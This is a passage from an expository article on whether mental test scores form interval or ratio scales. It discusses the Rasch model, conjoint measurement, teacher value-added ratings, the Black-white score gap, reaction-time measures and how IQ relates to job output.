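In the Rasch model, raising a person's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 logits, whether the problem involves counting or calculus. Ballou tested whether this fits with ordinary ideas of learning. He showed 108 staff and graduate students in his department two sets of seven mathematics problems. The easy set needed basic addition, subtraction and simple charts, while the hard set needed skills such as fractions, algebra and solid geometry. He asked them to suppose that student A could solve two of the easy problems and student B two of the hard ones, and to say which student would have to learn more mathematics to solve all seven in their set.

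According to the model, both students need the same increase in ability. Only 15 people chose that answer, while 47 chose student B, 13 chose student A and 33 thought the question had no definite answer. Ballou did not present this as a scientific survey, and some respondents told him they had thought about how long the learning would take. That is a reasonable way to interpret "more mathematics", but it measures the difference in hours rather than on the model's ability scale.

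Ballou examined scores from the Northwest Evaluation Association, whose adaptive tests use the Rasch model and draw all their problems from a single bank. In 2005, average reading scores were 14.7 points higher in third grade than in second, but only 1.9 points higher in ninth grade than in eighth. The spread of scores was about the same in ninth grade as in second. Older children may learn much less each year and differ no more in reading ability than seven-year-olds, or the same amount of learning may add fewer points at higher levels of the scale. The answers to the test questions cannot show which explanation is right.

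### Rating teachers on a stretched scale

Researchers use differences between scores to estimate a teacher's "value added", the teacher's contribution to students' progress. Ballou examined how mildly stretching the score scale would change such differences, using mathematics scores from 98,760 students in grades 2 to 8 in a southern US state. He looked for a new scale on which the median student would gain the same amount every year, and a gently curved function of the original scores produced one.

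He then calculated how much students at different levels had to gain to keep their rank in the next grade. Between second and third grade, the required gain at the 90th percentile was 0.95 times the gain at the 10th percentile on the original scale and 7.9 times that gain on the new scale. The effect was weaker in later grades. Between seventh and eighth grade, the ratio was 1.13 on the original scale and 2.35 on the new one. A teacher with many high-scoring students could therefore look much better on the new scale, with no change in what any student had learned.

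Ballou also compared two ways of rating 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in one large district. The conventional method was a regression that predicted each student's score from the previous year's score and estimated how much the teacher added. His alternative, which used only the order of scores, compared each teacher's students with students elsewhere in the district who had similar earlier scores. The teacher gained a point each time their student scored higher and lost a point each time their student scored lower.

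Both methods placed the same 47 teachers in the top quarter of 59. If the district rewarded that quarter, 24 teachers would gain or lose a reward depending on the method. One teacher in ten moved by at least 45 places, and three teachers moved between the top and bottom quarters. Stretching may not be the only cause, because the alternative method is also less sensitive to random errors in scores and gives a teacher more credit for helping many students slightly than for helping a few students a lot. The experiment with the new scale is therefore better evidence about scaling, while the comparison of teachers shows how much can depend on whether we trust the distances between scores.

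### Measuring a gap as children grow

The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that Black children in the United States started kindergarten modestly behind white children in reading, and that the gap grew during the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, asked whether the gap would still grow if the scores were put on a different scale. In their example of how it might not, a test records whether children can recite the alphabet, recognise letters and read. Giving one point for each skill treats learning to read as a step equal to learning the alphabet. If one step matters far more than another, the gap between two groups can grow or shrink over a year even if every child learns exactly one new skill.

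They used two surveys, one of 11,414 children and another with about 2,800 children in each grade. In each, they searched for order-preserving changes of scale that would make the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They also looked for scales on which an earlier test best predicted a later one. The table gives the gap between average scores, in SDs, in kindergarten and then in third grade.

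| Scale | Larger survey | Smaller survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.24 to 0.19 |

On the published scores, the gap grows by about a third of an SD in both surveys. Other scales that keep every child in the same order make the gap almost constant, nearly eliminate it or multiply it several times. Dividing by the SD does not stop the result from depending on the scale, because a nonlinear stretch changes both the SD and the difference between averages.

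The most extreme scales may not be believable. In the smaller survey, these scales put most children on a few levels with large jumps between them. Bond and Lang conceded that the range of possible results was too wide to be useful, so they added the scales chosen for prediction. Even these produced different results in the two surveys. However, the smaller survey's scale is uncertain for older children, because about 18% of the third-graders scored above every kindergartner.

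Some findings held on all four scales. In the larger survey, white children had higher average scores in every grade. The gap at the start of kindergarten roughly disappeared when Bond and Lang adjusted for family circumstances such as socioeconomic status and the number of books at home. The growth of the gap was much less robust, because measuring it requires comparing a difference among five-year-olds with a difference among nine-year-olds at another part of the scale.

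Bond and Lang's follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black-white gap was large from the start and stayed roughly constant. Years of education have a true zero and a regular unit, so this scale has a meaning outside the test. But the scale still depends on the outcome chosen. Bond and Lang had already pointed out that tying scores to wages gives a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages. If one child's improvement raises a future salary from $20,000 to $40,000 and another's from $60,000 to $100,000, the second child gains more dollars, but the first gains proportionally more.

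## Tests of whether mental ability is a quantity

People who argue about which ability scale has equal steps assume that ability comes in amounts, so that one gap between people can be larger than another. Binet doubted that his own test measured such amounts. In a paper with Simon, he wrote that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because we can't lay intellectual qualities against each other as we can lengths. He thought it gave "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes was as good as a measure. Michell (2012) reports in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that Terman underlined the phrase about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

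Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks Binet was right. He argues that an attribute can have an order without being a quantity. In the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal, an example he takes from Kant, each concept is more general than the last. But the difference between humans and other primates is of a different kind from the difference between primates and other mammals, so neither is larger, and they are not equal either.

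Mathematical ability might be an ordered series of skills. Someone who can do algebra can usually also do fractions, and someone who can do fractions can add. But going from addition to fractions requires a different kind of learning than going from fractions to algebra. If ability is no more than such a series, the question of whether the step from IQ 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 has no answer. Teaching that helps at one level might do nothing at another, and the best way to describe a person's ability would be to list what they know and can do.

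Skills that differ in kind could still depend on a single quantity. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, Michell notes, although temperature is a quantity. Similarly, some general capacity could make addition, fractions and algebra all easier to learn. Michell replies that nobody knows whether such a capacity exists, and that if it does, nobody has shown that it is a quantity. He complains that psychologists haven't tried to find out. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) calls a science pathological when its mainstream accepts a hypothesis without seriously testing it and doesn't notice that it has skipped the test. He thinks psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests, has done this with the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities.

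Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Discourse on measurement* that test scores don't necessarily measure something just because they predict things outside the test. The number of Beach Boys records a person has bought correlates with age, so it would predict arthritis and heart disease, but it doesn't measure health. They also object to a published claim that lead exposure had caused the loss of 824,097,690 IQ points by 2015. Adding up points lost by different people makes sense only if a point is the same amount everywhere on the scale.

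### Finding equal steps from order alone

For a long time it seemed that psychologists could only rank people by ability, because nobody can combine two people's abilities the way one can combine two weights on a balance. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory, additive conjoint measurement, that doesn't require physical combination. It applies when two things jointly affect a third, as a person's ability and a problem's easiness affect the chance of success. The theory uses only the order of those chances. If we can give each person and each problem a number so that the sums put all the chances in the right order, ability and easiness have additive structure. The Rasch model is one such case, in which the sum is the logarithm of the odds of success, called the logit.

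This method compares gaps in ability between people by switching from one problem to another. The table gives the percentage of people in each of three invented groups who solve each of three problems.

| Group | Hard problem | Medium problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 27 | 50 | 73 |
| Middle | 45 | 69 | 86 |
| Strong | 65 | 83 | 93 |

An additive table must satisfy single cancellation, which means that the groups come in the same order on every problem and the problems come in the same order for every group. This table satisfies it because the percentages rise along each row and down each column. Two problems with different slopes can violate it, because which one is harder can depend on the person.

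Double cancellation is a condition on the gaps between groups and between problems. The weak group solves the medium problem more often (50%) than the middle group solves the hard one (45%), so swapping the hard problem for the medium one helps more than moving from the weak group to the middle group. The middle group solves the easy problem more often (86%) than the strong group solves the medium one (83%), so swapping the medium problem for the easy one helps more than moving from the middle group to the strong group. If these advantages add up, swapping hard for easy must help more than moving from weak to strong. The weak group should then solve the easy problem more often than the strong group solves the hard one, and it does (73% to 65%).

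In symbols, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the abilities of the weak, middle and strong groups, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the easiness of the hard, medium and easy problems. The two observations are

a₁ + e₂ > a₂ + e₁ and a₂ + e₃ > a₃ + e₂

Adding them puts a₂ and e₂ on both sides, where they cancel, leaving a₁ + e₃ > a₃ + e₁. The name comes from these two cancellations.

Now suppose the weak group solved the easy problem only 55% of the time, with the other eight numbers unchanged. The percentages would still rise along every row and down every column, so we could still rank the groups and the problems. But 55% is below the strong group's 65% on the hard problem, and additivity requires it to be higher. No order-preserving stretch of the percentages can put 55 above 65, so these groups and problems would have no additive scale.

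Two steps in ability are equal if the same change of problem exactly offsets each of them, so comparisons like these, made across many groups and problems, narrow down the size of each step. They provide the ranking of gaps that Suppes and Zinnes's observer needed. However, a larger table can pass double cancellation and other simple conditions of the same type without being additive, so it has to satisfy more complex ones too.

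### Checking the conditions on real answers

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, made an early attempt to check test data this way. A person's chance of solving a problem can't be observed directly, so they grouped people by raw score and used the share of each group that got each item right. They then went through every combination of three score groups and three items and counted those in which double cancellation could fail even with the rows and columns in order.

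Perline and his co-authors used two data sets. One recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had recently held a job, which the parole board used to judge their prospects. Double cancellation failed in 690 of 2,916 cases, or 24%. The other data set came from Rasch's own work and covered 1,094 Danish military recruits who took one subtest of an intelligence test. Double cancellation failed there in 625 of 5,586 cases, or 11%. Perline and his co-authors concluded that the parole data were not additive and that the recruits' data fitted reasonably well. However, the recruits' failure rate was at least four times as high as those in an earlier study of loudness they cited, which ranged from 0.2% to 2.6%.

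They also had a computer search for the stretch of the percentages that made each table as additive as possible, without requiring it to use logits. For the recruits, the resulting abilities correlated 0.99 with the Rasch estimates. The correlation was just as high for the parole data, which failed the test of additivity, so it can't be evidence that either table was additive.

A failure rate of 11% is hard to interpret because some failures come from chance. In the recruits' data, men with a raw score of 3 solved 6% of a medium pair of problems, while men who scored 4 solved 4% of a harder set. Men who scored 4 solved 84% of an easy pair, and men who scored 8 solved 79% of the medium pair. Given these two comparisons, double cancellation requires the men who scored 3 to do better on the easy pair than the men who scored 8 did on the harder set. They did worse, 48% against 62%. But the condition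 applies only because 6% is more than 4%, and just 49 men scored 3. If they had given about three fewer correct answers on the medium pair, this case would not have counted as a failure.

In 2001 the statistician George Karabatsos introduced a method that allows for such accidents, and Benjamin Domingue later improved it. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) describes Domingue's version, which draws 5,000 three-by-three tables at random from the full data. For each cell, it estimates the range of percentages compatible with the cancellation conditions, given the number of people in the cell. It counts a violation only if the observed percentage falls outside that range.

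Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that an existing test scale that seemed to meet the conditions under Karabatsos's method failed them under his improved version. He also simulated how unequal steps would affect comparisons of schools and educational programmes, and the distortions were small. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the scores, but it depends on the kinds of distortion he simulated, and Ballou's teacher ratings were more sensitive.

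Even data generated by the Rasch model contain some violations, and their number depends on how many people and problems there are. Student and Read therefore compare the rate in a real data set with the rates in simulated Rasch data of the same size. When they tested this comparison on simulations with built-in violations, it was poor at detecting them with 250 people but worked quite consistently with 1,000. Perline and his co-authors had no such comparison, so we can't tell from their 11% whether the recruits' answers were incompatible with an additive scale or only noisy.

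Other checks have gone against additivity. Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016), in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, cite several studies in which the shares of correct answers violated the cancellation conditions even though the Rasch model might fit the same data. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, proposed a stricter test that covers the whole hierarchy of conditions beyond double cancellation. This literature is still small for a field that produces so many test scores. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, reviewed four decades of theory and found that very little of it had reached mainstream psychology. With so few tests, Michell seems to me to be right that psychologists rarely check whether ability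 is a quantity, but the results so far are too mixed to show that ability has only an order.

### Random error and the Rasch paradox

In the best-known defence of psychometrics against Michell, *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) point out that the original theory of conjoint measurement leaves no room for error. Its counterpart in testing is the Guttman scale, on which anybody who solves a hard problem also solves every easier one. Hardly any psychological test fits this pattern. They argue that allowing for slips and lucky answers leads to item response models, and that the Rasch model is conjoint measurement with chance added.

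Psychologists regularly test these models and often reject them. Such a test can't isolate the claim that ability is a quantity, because it also tests the assumptions that only one ability matters and that the response curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this as normal in science, where no hypothesis is ever tested alone. They concede that Michell's criticism applies to researchers who add up correct answers and call the total a measurement.

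They also argue that ability could still be a quantity if the data failed a cancellation test. Suppose a badly written problem leads the cleverest people to look for a more complicated answer than the test maker intended. That problem could then be harder than another one for them but easier for everyone else. The table would not be additive, even if intelligence were a quantity.

In principle this is correct, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since researchers can always blame the test problems for a poor fit. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) says that when a model doesn't fit, test makers throw out the problems that caused the misfit. He checked six textbooks and found no mention of the possibility that a model had failed because the attribute was not a quantity. He also doesn't accept a good fit as evidence that the attribute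 is a quantity. He wrote a set of attitude statements whose meanings gave them only an order, and people's responses fitted a quantitative model almost perfectly.

His deeper objection is that the distances in the Rasch model depend on random error. If two people with abilities of 1 and 3 logits try a problem with a difficulty of 0, the model gives them a 73% and a 95% chance of solving it. The difference between these chances is evidence of how far apart their abilities are. Without random error, both people would solve the problem every time. A problem with a difficulty of 2 would still separate them, but it would show only who is ahead. The model would have become a Guttman scale, which gives an order but no distances. In physics, less error means better measurement, but removing all error from the Rasch model leaves no measurement, a result known as the "Rasch paradox".

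Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, argue that there is no Rasch paradox and that the argument for one confuses the formal model, ideas about what people do when they answer, and the data they produce. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues that the paradox is genuine. Heene and his co-authors agree with him because they think the problem lies in the model itself, not in errors in particular data.

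A balance helps to show how much the paradox proves. A perfect balance reveals only which of two objects is heavier, but that doesn't mean weight is only an order. If the balance wobbled at random, the lighter object would sometimes seem heavier, and the frequency of these mistakes would indicate how close the two weights were, provided the wobble was the same for light and heavy objects. So errors can carry information about the size of a difference. With weights, we can check the wobble by other means, such as combining objects, whereas the Rasch model has to assume the shape of the error.

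The cancellation conditions are a partial substitute for that check. The two sides disagree less about them than their language suggests. Michell allows that answers could reveal more than an order if the conditions held. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) defends the model but accepts that fitting it doesn't automatically achieve conjoint measurement, though in principle it could.

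### An interval scale without a zero

If a test met every condition when given to thousands of people, their abilities and the difficulties of its problems would lie on an interval scale with a common unit, at least for problems like those on the test.

We still could not say that one person was twice as able as another. The percentages in the invented table come from a Rasch model in which the three groups have abilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, so the strong group appears to have twice the ability of the middle group. If we add 1 to each ability and subtract 1 from the easiness of each problem, every sum of ability and easiness stays the same, and so does every percentage. But the abilities are now 1, 1.8 and 2.6, and the strong group has about 1.44 times the ability of the middle group. A true zero would have to come from a theory of what it means to have no ability, because the order of the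 chances in a table cannot provide one, however large the table is.

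## Human mental performance measured in seconds, items and trials

Seconds, remembered digits and practice attempts all have a true zero, so we can say that one person took twice as long as another without a theory of "no ability". It is harder to say what ratio corresponds to a given gap in IQ. David Wechsler, whose 1939 test used deviation IQs, had already looked for ratios between people in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), where he asked how far apart the most and least able people are.

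### Wechsler's range ratios

Wechsler found some ninety studies with good data in the literature, each covering about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. They included bodily measurements, such as height and pulse, and performances, such as card sorting and memory span. For each measure, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the larger value by the smaller. He left out the person at each end because extreme values are unreliable, and he did not use the SD because very few of his data sets followed a normal curve. The psychologist William Stephenson listed some of the results in his 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities*.

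| Measure | Ratio between the 999th and 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is usually believed. But two of these ratios, for body temperature and IQ, don't compare true amounts. The body temperature ratio must come from Celsius or Fahrenheit, since in kelvins it would be below 1.01. The IQs were presumably the old quotients, which compared ages, not amounts of intelligence.

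The other ratios are legitimate, but they depend on which two people we compare. Suppose men's heights have a mean of 175 cm and an SD of 7 cm. If we rank 1,000 men from shortest to tallest, the 999th is about 1.26 times as tall as the 2nd, while the man at the 75th percentile is only 1.06 times as tall as the man at the 25th.

Stephenson admired the book but thought Wechsler could have found much larger ratios for mental abilities. He put the corresponding scores at 50 and 400, a ratio of 8, on an intelligence test that about 400 applicants to University College London took each year. He attributed this ratio to the time limit on each question, which left the weakest applicants too little time to finish. With a 30-second limit, a person who needs 25 seconds per question solves them all and one who needs 35 seconds solves none, although the second takes only 1.4 times as long.

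A more recent criticism concerns Wechsler's use of "capacity" as a synonym for ability. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* (Genetics and Human Agency), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects that a car boot's capacity is how much it could hold, not how many suitcases are in it now. Wechsler's ratios compare how people performed when tested, and don't show how much better the slower card sorters could have become.

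### Reaction time as a ratio scale

In *Clocking the Mind*, Jensen (2006) argued that mental chronometry, the timing of simple mental tasks, gives psychology a true ratio scale, whereas all tests based on items are essentially ordinal. He contrasted it with Thurstone's attempt to find a zero for intelligence. Thurstone noticed that the average and spread of scores both grow as children get older. He extended these trends back to the age at which the spread would vanish, a few months or weeks before birth, and put zero intelligence there. On the resulting scale, a newborn has about a tenth of a ten-year-old's intelligence, and a ten-year-old has about two-thirds of a twenty-year-old's. The scale assumes equal steps at every age and a single ability that stays the same throughout childhood. Timing a task requires neither assumption, and Jensen considered both questionable.

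In a typical reaction-time experiment, a person holds down a button and lifts a finger as soon as a light comes on. This measures simple reaction time if there is one light, and choice reaction time if there are several, each with its own button to press. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, compared both kinds of reaction time with scores on a general intelligence test in a population sample of 900 people aged about 56. People with higher scores tended to take less time, with a correlation between score and time of −0.31 for simple reaction time and −0.49 for a choice among four responses.

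Earlier studies had found weaker links between reaction time and intelligence, with an average correlation of −0.22 according to an article in The Psychologist. At that level the two share about 5% of their variance, compared with 24% for the four-choice task in the population sample. The article attributes such underestimates to samples in which people differ too little in ability. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 or 69 and reported that the relationship also varies with age.

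Inspection time doesn't include the finger movement. The experimenter shows a simple figure, such as two lines of different lengths, and finds the shortest display time at which a person can reliably say which line is longer. This time also correlates with intelligence test scores.

### From 15 IQ points to milliseconds

A 2013 blog post, *The ordinal scale of IQ could be converted to an interval scale*, proposed an IQ based on reaction time. It used an average of 250 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 47 milliseconds for men, with each standard deviation worth 15 points. A man who reacts in 203 milliseconds would score 115 and be 1.23 times as fast as the average man. The post suggested that such ratios could be ratios of intelligence if we defined intelligence as something like the speed of the nervous system, though it acknowledged that this would change the concept.

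The factor of 1.23 doesn't apply to people with an ordinary IQ of 115, because most of them are not a full SD faster than average. The expected reaction time for a given IQ has to include the correlation:

expected time = 250 − 0.31 × 47 × (IQ − 100) / 15

At an IQ of 115 this gives 235 milliseconds, so the expected ratio for a 15-point gap is 250/235, or 1.06. If the line stayed straight, people with an IQ of 140 would average 211 milliseconds and people with an IQ of 70 would average 279, a ratio of 1.32. This calculation is rough because the correlation comes from a different sample than the average and SD. It also assumes the relationship is a straight line, which Der and Deary note researchers rarely check.

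Even if these averages were exact, they would only weakly predict which of two particular people reacts faster. Among people with the same IQ, reaction times would still have an SD of about 45 milliseconds, three times the 15-millisecond difference expected between people with IQs of 100 and 115. If we picked one person from each of those two groups, the person with the lower IQ would react faster about 41% of the time.

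The formula also can't be reversed to predict IQ from reaction time. People with an IQ of 115 average 235 milliseconds, but people who react in 235 milliseconds have an average IQ of about 101. Their times are 0.31 SDs better than average, and their average IQ is even closer to the mean because the correlation is imperfect. So, unlike degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, IQ points and milliseconds have no fixed conversion.

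### Why tasks give different ratios

Part of a reaction time has little to do with how hard the decision is. Jensen timed 25 university students who had to lift a finger and then press a button next to the light. Their average reaction time, up to the moment the finger lifted, was

304 + 26 × (number of bits) milliseconds

The number of bits is how many times we must double 1 to get the number of possible lights, so eight lights make 3 bits. Suppose one person needs 26 milliseconds for each bit and another needs 52, each on top of the same fixed 304 milliseconds. With one light, which is 0 bits, they would be equally fast. With eight lights they would take 382 and 460 milliseconds, so the second person would take only 1.2 times as long, despite needing twice as long for each bit.

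Even the time per bit depends partly on the movement, so comparing only the times per bit would not isolate the thinking. When the students only had to lift the finger, the fixed part fell to 275 milliseconds and the time per bit to 18 milliseconds. The time per bit also predicts intelligence test scores less well than the whole reaction time does.

Very simple tasks also limit how large a ratio can be. The blog post on reaction-time IQ puts the physical minimum for a reaction between 100 and 150 milliseconds. If the average is 250 milliseconds, nobody can be more than 2.5 times as fast as average. Hard problems have no such limit, and some people never finish them. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition of a mental speed task as one that anyone could solve with enough time. Speed tests therefore give finite ratios partly because researchers choose tasks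 that everybody can do.

Memory span is the longest list, usually of digits, that a person can repeat after hearing it once. A person with a span of eight digits can repeat a list twice as long as a person with a span of four can. But if both were given lists of six digits, the first would repeat nearly all the lists correctly and the second almost none. List length and number of correct lists both start from zero, but they give very different ratios for the same two memories.

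Times can also be expressed as speeds. This doesn't affect the ratio between two individuals, because half the time is twice the speed, but it can change the ratio between group averages. Suppose two people in one group react in 200 and 400 milliseconds, and both people in another group react in 300. The average times are equal, but the first group's speeds are 5 and 2.5 reactions per second, which average 3.75, or 12.5% more than the second group's average of 3.33.

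### Practice needed to learn

The largest ratio in Stephenson's list, 3.81, was for learning. Jensen likewise held that people differ more as tasks become more complex, and that practice widens the differences unless the task has a low ceiling. But *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) reported that students learn at remarkably similar rates. The study used 1.3 million records of practice from nearly 7,000 learners in 27 data sets, mostly from online courses and tutoring programs in subjects like mathematics, science and languages.

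Their model resembles the Rasch model, with a term added for practice. A student's log-odds of answering correctly equal a starting level plus a learning rate times the number of earlier attempts at the same skill. The typical student started at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. Students at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% correct, and students at the 75th needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate needed 8 and 7 attempts, respectively.

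The ratio of 13 to 4 depends heavily on the 80% target. The table extends the calculation to higher targets, for students who start at 55% and 74% and learn at the same typical rate.

| Target | Attempts needed from 55% | Attempts needed from 74% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 22.1 | 12.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 30.4 | 21.2 | 1.4 |

The student who starts lower always needs about nine more attempts than the other, so the ratio of their attempts falls as the target rises. Although attempts have a true zero, "needs three times as much practice" is true only for a particular target.

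How similar learning rates look also depends on the unit. *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, Justin Skycak's critique of the study, argues that students at the 75th percentile gained accuracy 1.5 times as fast as students at the 25th, and twice as fast in log-odds. He prefers log-odds because accuracy is harder to raise when it is already high. His factor of 2 is hard to reconcile with the study's median figures, a rate of 0.09 logits and a gap of 0.018 between the two percentiles, which imply a ratio of about 1.2. Those medians are taken across many courses, some of which could have larger ratios.

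Wechsler's ratio of 3.81 conflicts with these numbers less than it seems to, because he compared people near the extremes. If the logarithms of learning scores follow a normal curve, a ratio of 3.81 between the 999th and 2nd person in 1,000 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with the same kind of model. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, found similar learning rates among more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course and found that students' preparation in mathematics was related to what they knew at the start but hardly at all to how fast they learned.

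But starting knowledge may already include some learning. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that students receive a lesson before they practise. If one student learns much more from the lesson, the advantage appears in the model as a higher starting level, and the estimated learning rates of the two students can still be equal.

The estimates of learning rate also depend on which attempts go into the model. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, obtained 26 of the 27 data sets and closely reproduced the original results. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 data sets. The SD of starting knowledge barely changed, but the SD of learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the average rate rose by only 18%.

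A likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and more slowly later, while the model fits a straight line in log-odds. A student with 100 attempts gets a flatter line than a student with ten, even if both improved equally fast at the start. Long runs of practice also dominate the data. In one course, 16% of the runs supplied 80% of the attempts. Lee and colleagues do not claim to know the true spread or how much each possible cause contributes, but their results make it unsafe to treat the small differences in the original study as a fact about the students. The model also does not relate learning to IQ, so none of these figures gives a learning ratio for a 15-point gap.

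### Averaging the ratios

Averaging two people's speed ratios across many tasks does not give a single ratio of intelligence, because the result depends on the averaging method and the choice of tasks. Suppose A is twice as fast as B on one task and half as fast on another. The average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which makes A 25% faster than B, but the same calculation also makes B 25% faster than A. The geometric mean (here, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together) avoids this contradiction and gives 1, but it still depends on which tasks are chosen. If A reacts 1.06 times as fast as B and learns 1.4 times as fast, the geometric mean is 1.09 for ten reaction tasks and one learning task, and 1.37 for one reaction task and ten learning tasks.

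Jensen reports that timed tasks have a general factor of their own, closely related to g. Giving more weight to the tasks that correlate best with this factor may be less arbitrary than other weightings, but correlations contain no information about where zero lies. If every reaction took everybody 300 milliseconds longer, all the correlations would stay the same, but a person who had been twice as fast as another, at 200 milliseconds against 400, would be only 1.4 times as fast.

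## From test scores to work output and achievement

Work output often has a true zero, as reaction time does, so one cashier can serve twice as many customers as another, and one researcher can publish twice as many papers. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how well mental tests predict such differences, mainly to help employers decide whom to hire. Their results can be used to estimate the expected difference in output between people with different IQs.

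If test scores have a correlation of r with output, and the relationship is a straight line, people who score one SD higher produce r SDs more on average. To express this as a percentage, we need to know how large one SD of output is compared with the output of an average worker:

expected gain in output (%) = r × score gap in SDs × SD of output (%)

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, used a formula of this kind to estimate what employers gain from better hiring methods. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, those hired score on average about 0.8 SDs above the mean for all applicants. With a correlation of 0.5 and an output SD of 32%, these hires should produce about 13% more than people hired at random.

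### How much workers differ

How much output varies between workers depends on the job. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found an SD of about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones, such as management and the professions. The spread was considerably larger in sales jobs.

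These figures include corrections for two distortions. Output counted over a short period exaggerates the lasting differences between workers, because some happen to have a good or bad week. But employers have already turned away some of the weaker applicants, so people in a job differ less than the people who applied for it.

### The dispute over the correlation

Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity. Their figure came from a study for the US Department of Labor that covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs and 0.58 in professional and managerial ones.

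The correlations that researchers observe among employees are lower than this. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of employees are bunched together and can't predict much about who will do better. Researchers correct for this "range restriction" with a standard formula:

corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the SD of applicants' scores divided by the SD of employees' scores. Suppose r is 0.25. If the SD of employees' scores is two-thirds that of applicants' scores, u is 1.5 and the corrected correlation is 0.36. If it is 90% as large, the corrected correlation is 0.28. So a researcher who thinks employers were more selective than they were will overestimate how well the test predicts performance.

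In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier reviews had systematically overcorrected in this way. They estimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.31. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests. Critics called the revision premature and objected that it depends on too many subjective decisions, including when to correct for range restriction at all. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives an even lower correlation of 0.22 for data from this century.

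The table shows the expected gain in output for a lead of 15 IQ points, treated as one SD, under each of these correlations.

| Complexity of the job | SD of output | Gain if r = 0.51 | Gain if r = 0.31 | Gain if r = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Medium | 32% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| High | 48% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 10.6% |

The contrast between jobs is larger if the correlation itself rises with job complexity, as Schmidt and Hunter reported. A 15-point lead then goes with 4.4% more output in unskilled work and 27.8% more in professional work.

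These percentages are rough estimates. Most studies behind the correlations used supervisors' ratings of performance, while the output spreads come from studies that measured or counted what people produced. Multiplying a correlation by an output spread therefore assumes that test scores predict output as well as they predict ratings. The formula also uses the SD of applicants' scores, which may be less than 15 IQ points. If applicants for a complex job have an SD of 12, a 15-point lead is 1.25 SDs, and with a correlation of 0.31 the gain rises from 14.9% to 18.6%.

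We can apply the same formula to the people with IQs of 140 and 70. In a complex job, with a correlation of 0.31, the first should produce about 140% of average output and the second about 70%. The ratio of their outputs is 2.0, which happens to equal the ratio of their IQs. But the output ratio is 1.3 in a simple job, and 3.2 in a complex job if the correlation is 0.51. Very few people with an IQ of 70 work as managers, so all the figures for complex jobs extrapolate well beyond the workers researchers have studied.

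### Individuals, groups and causes

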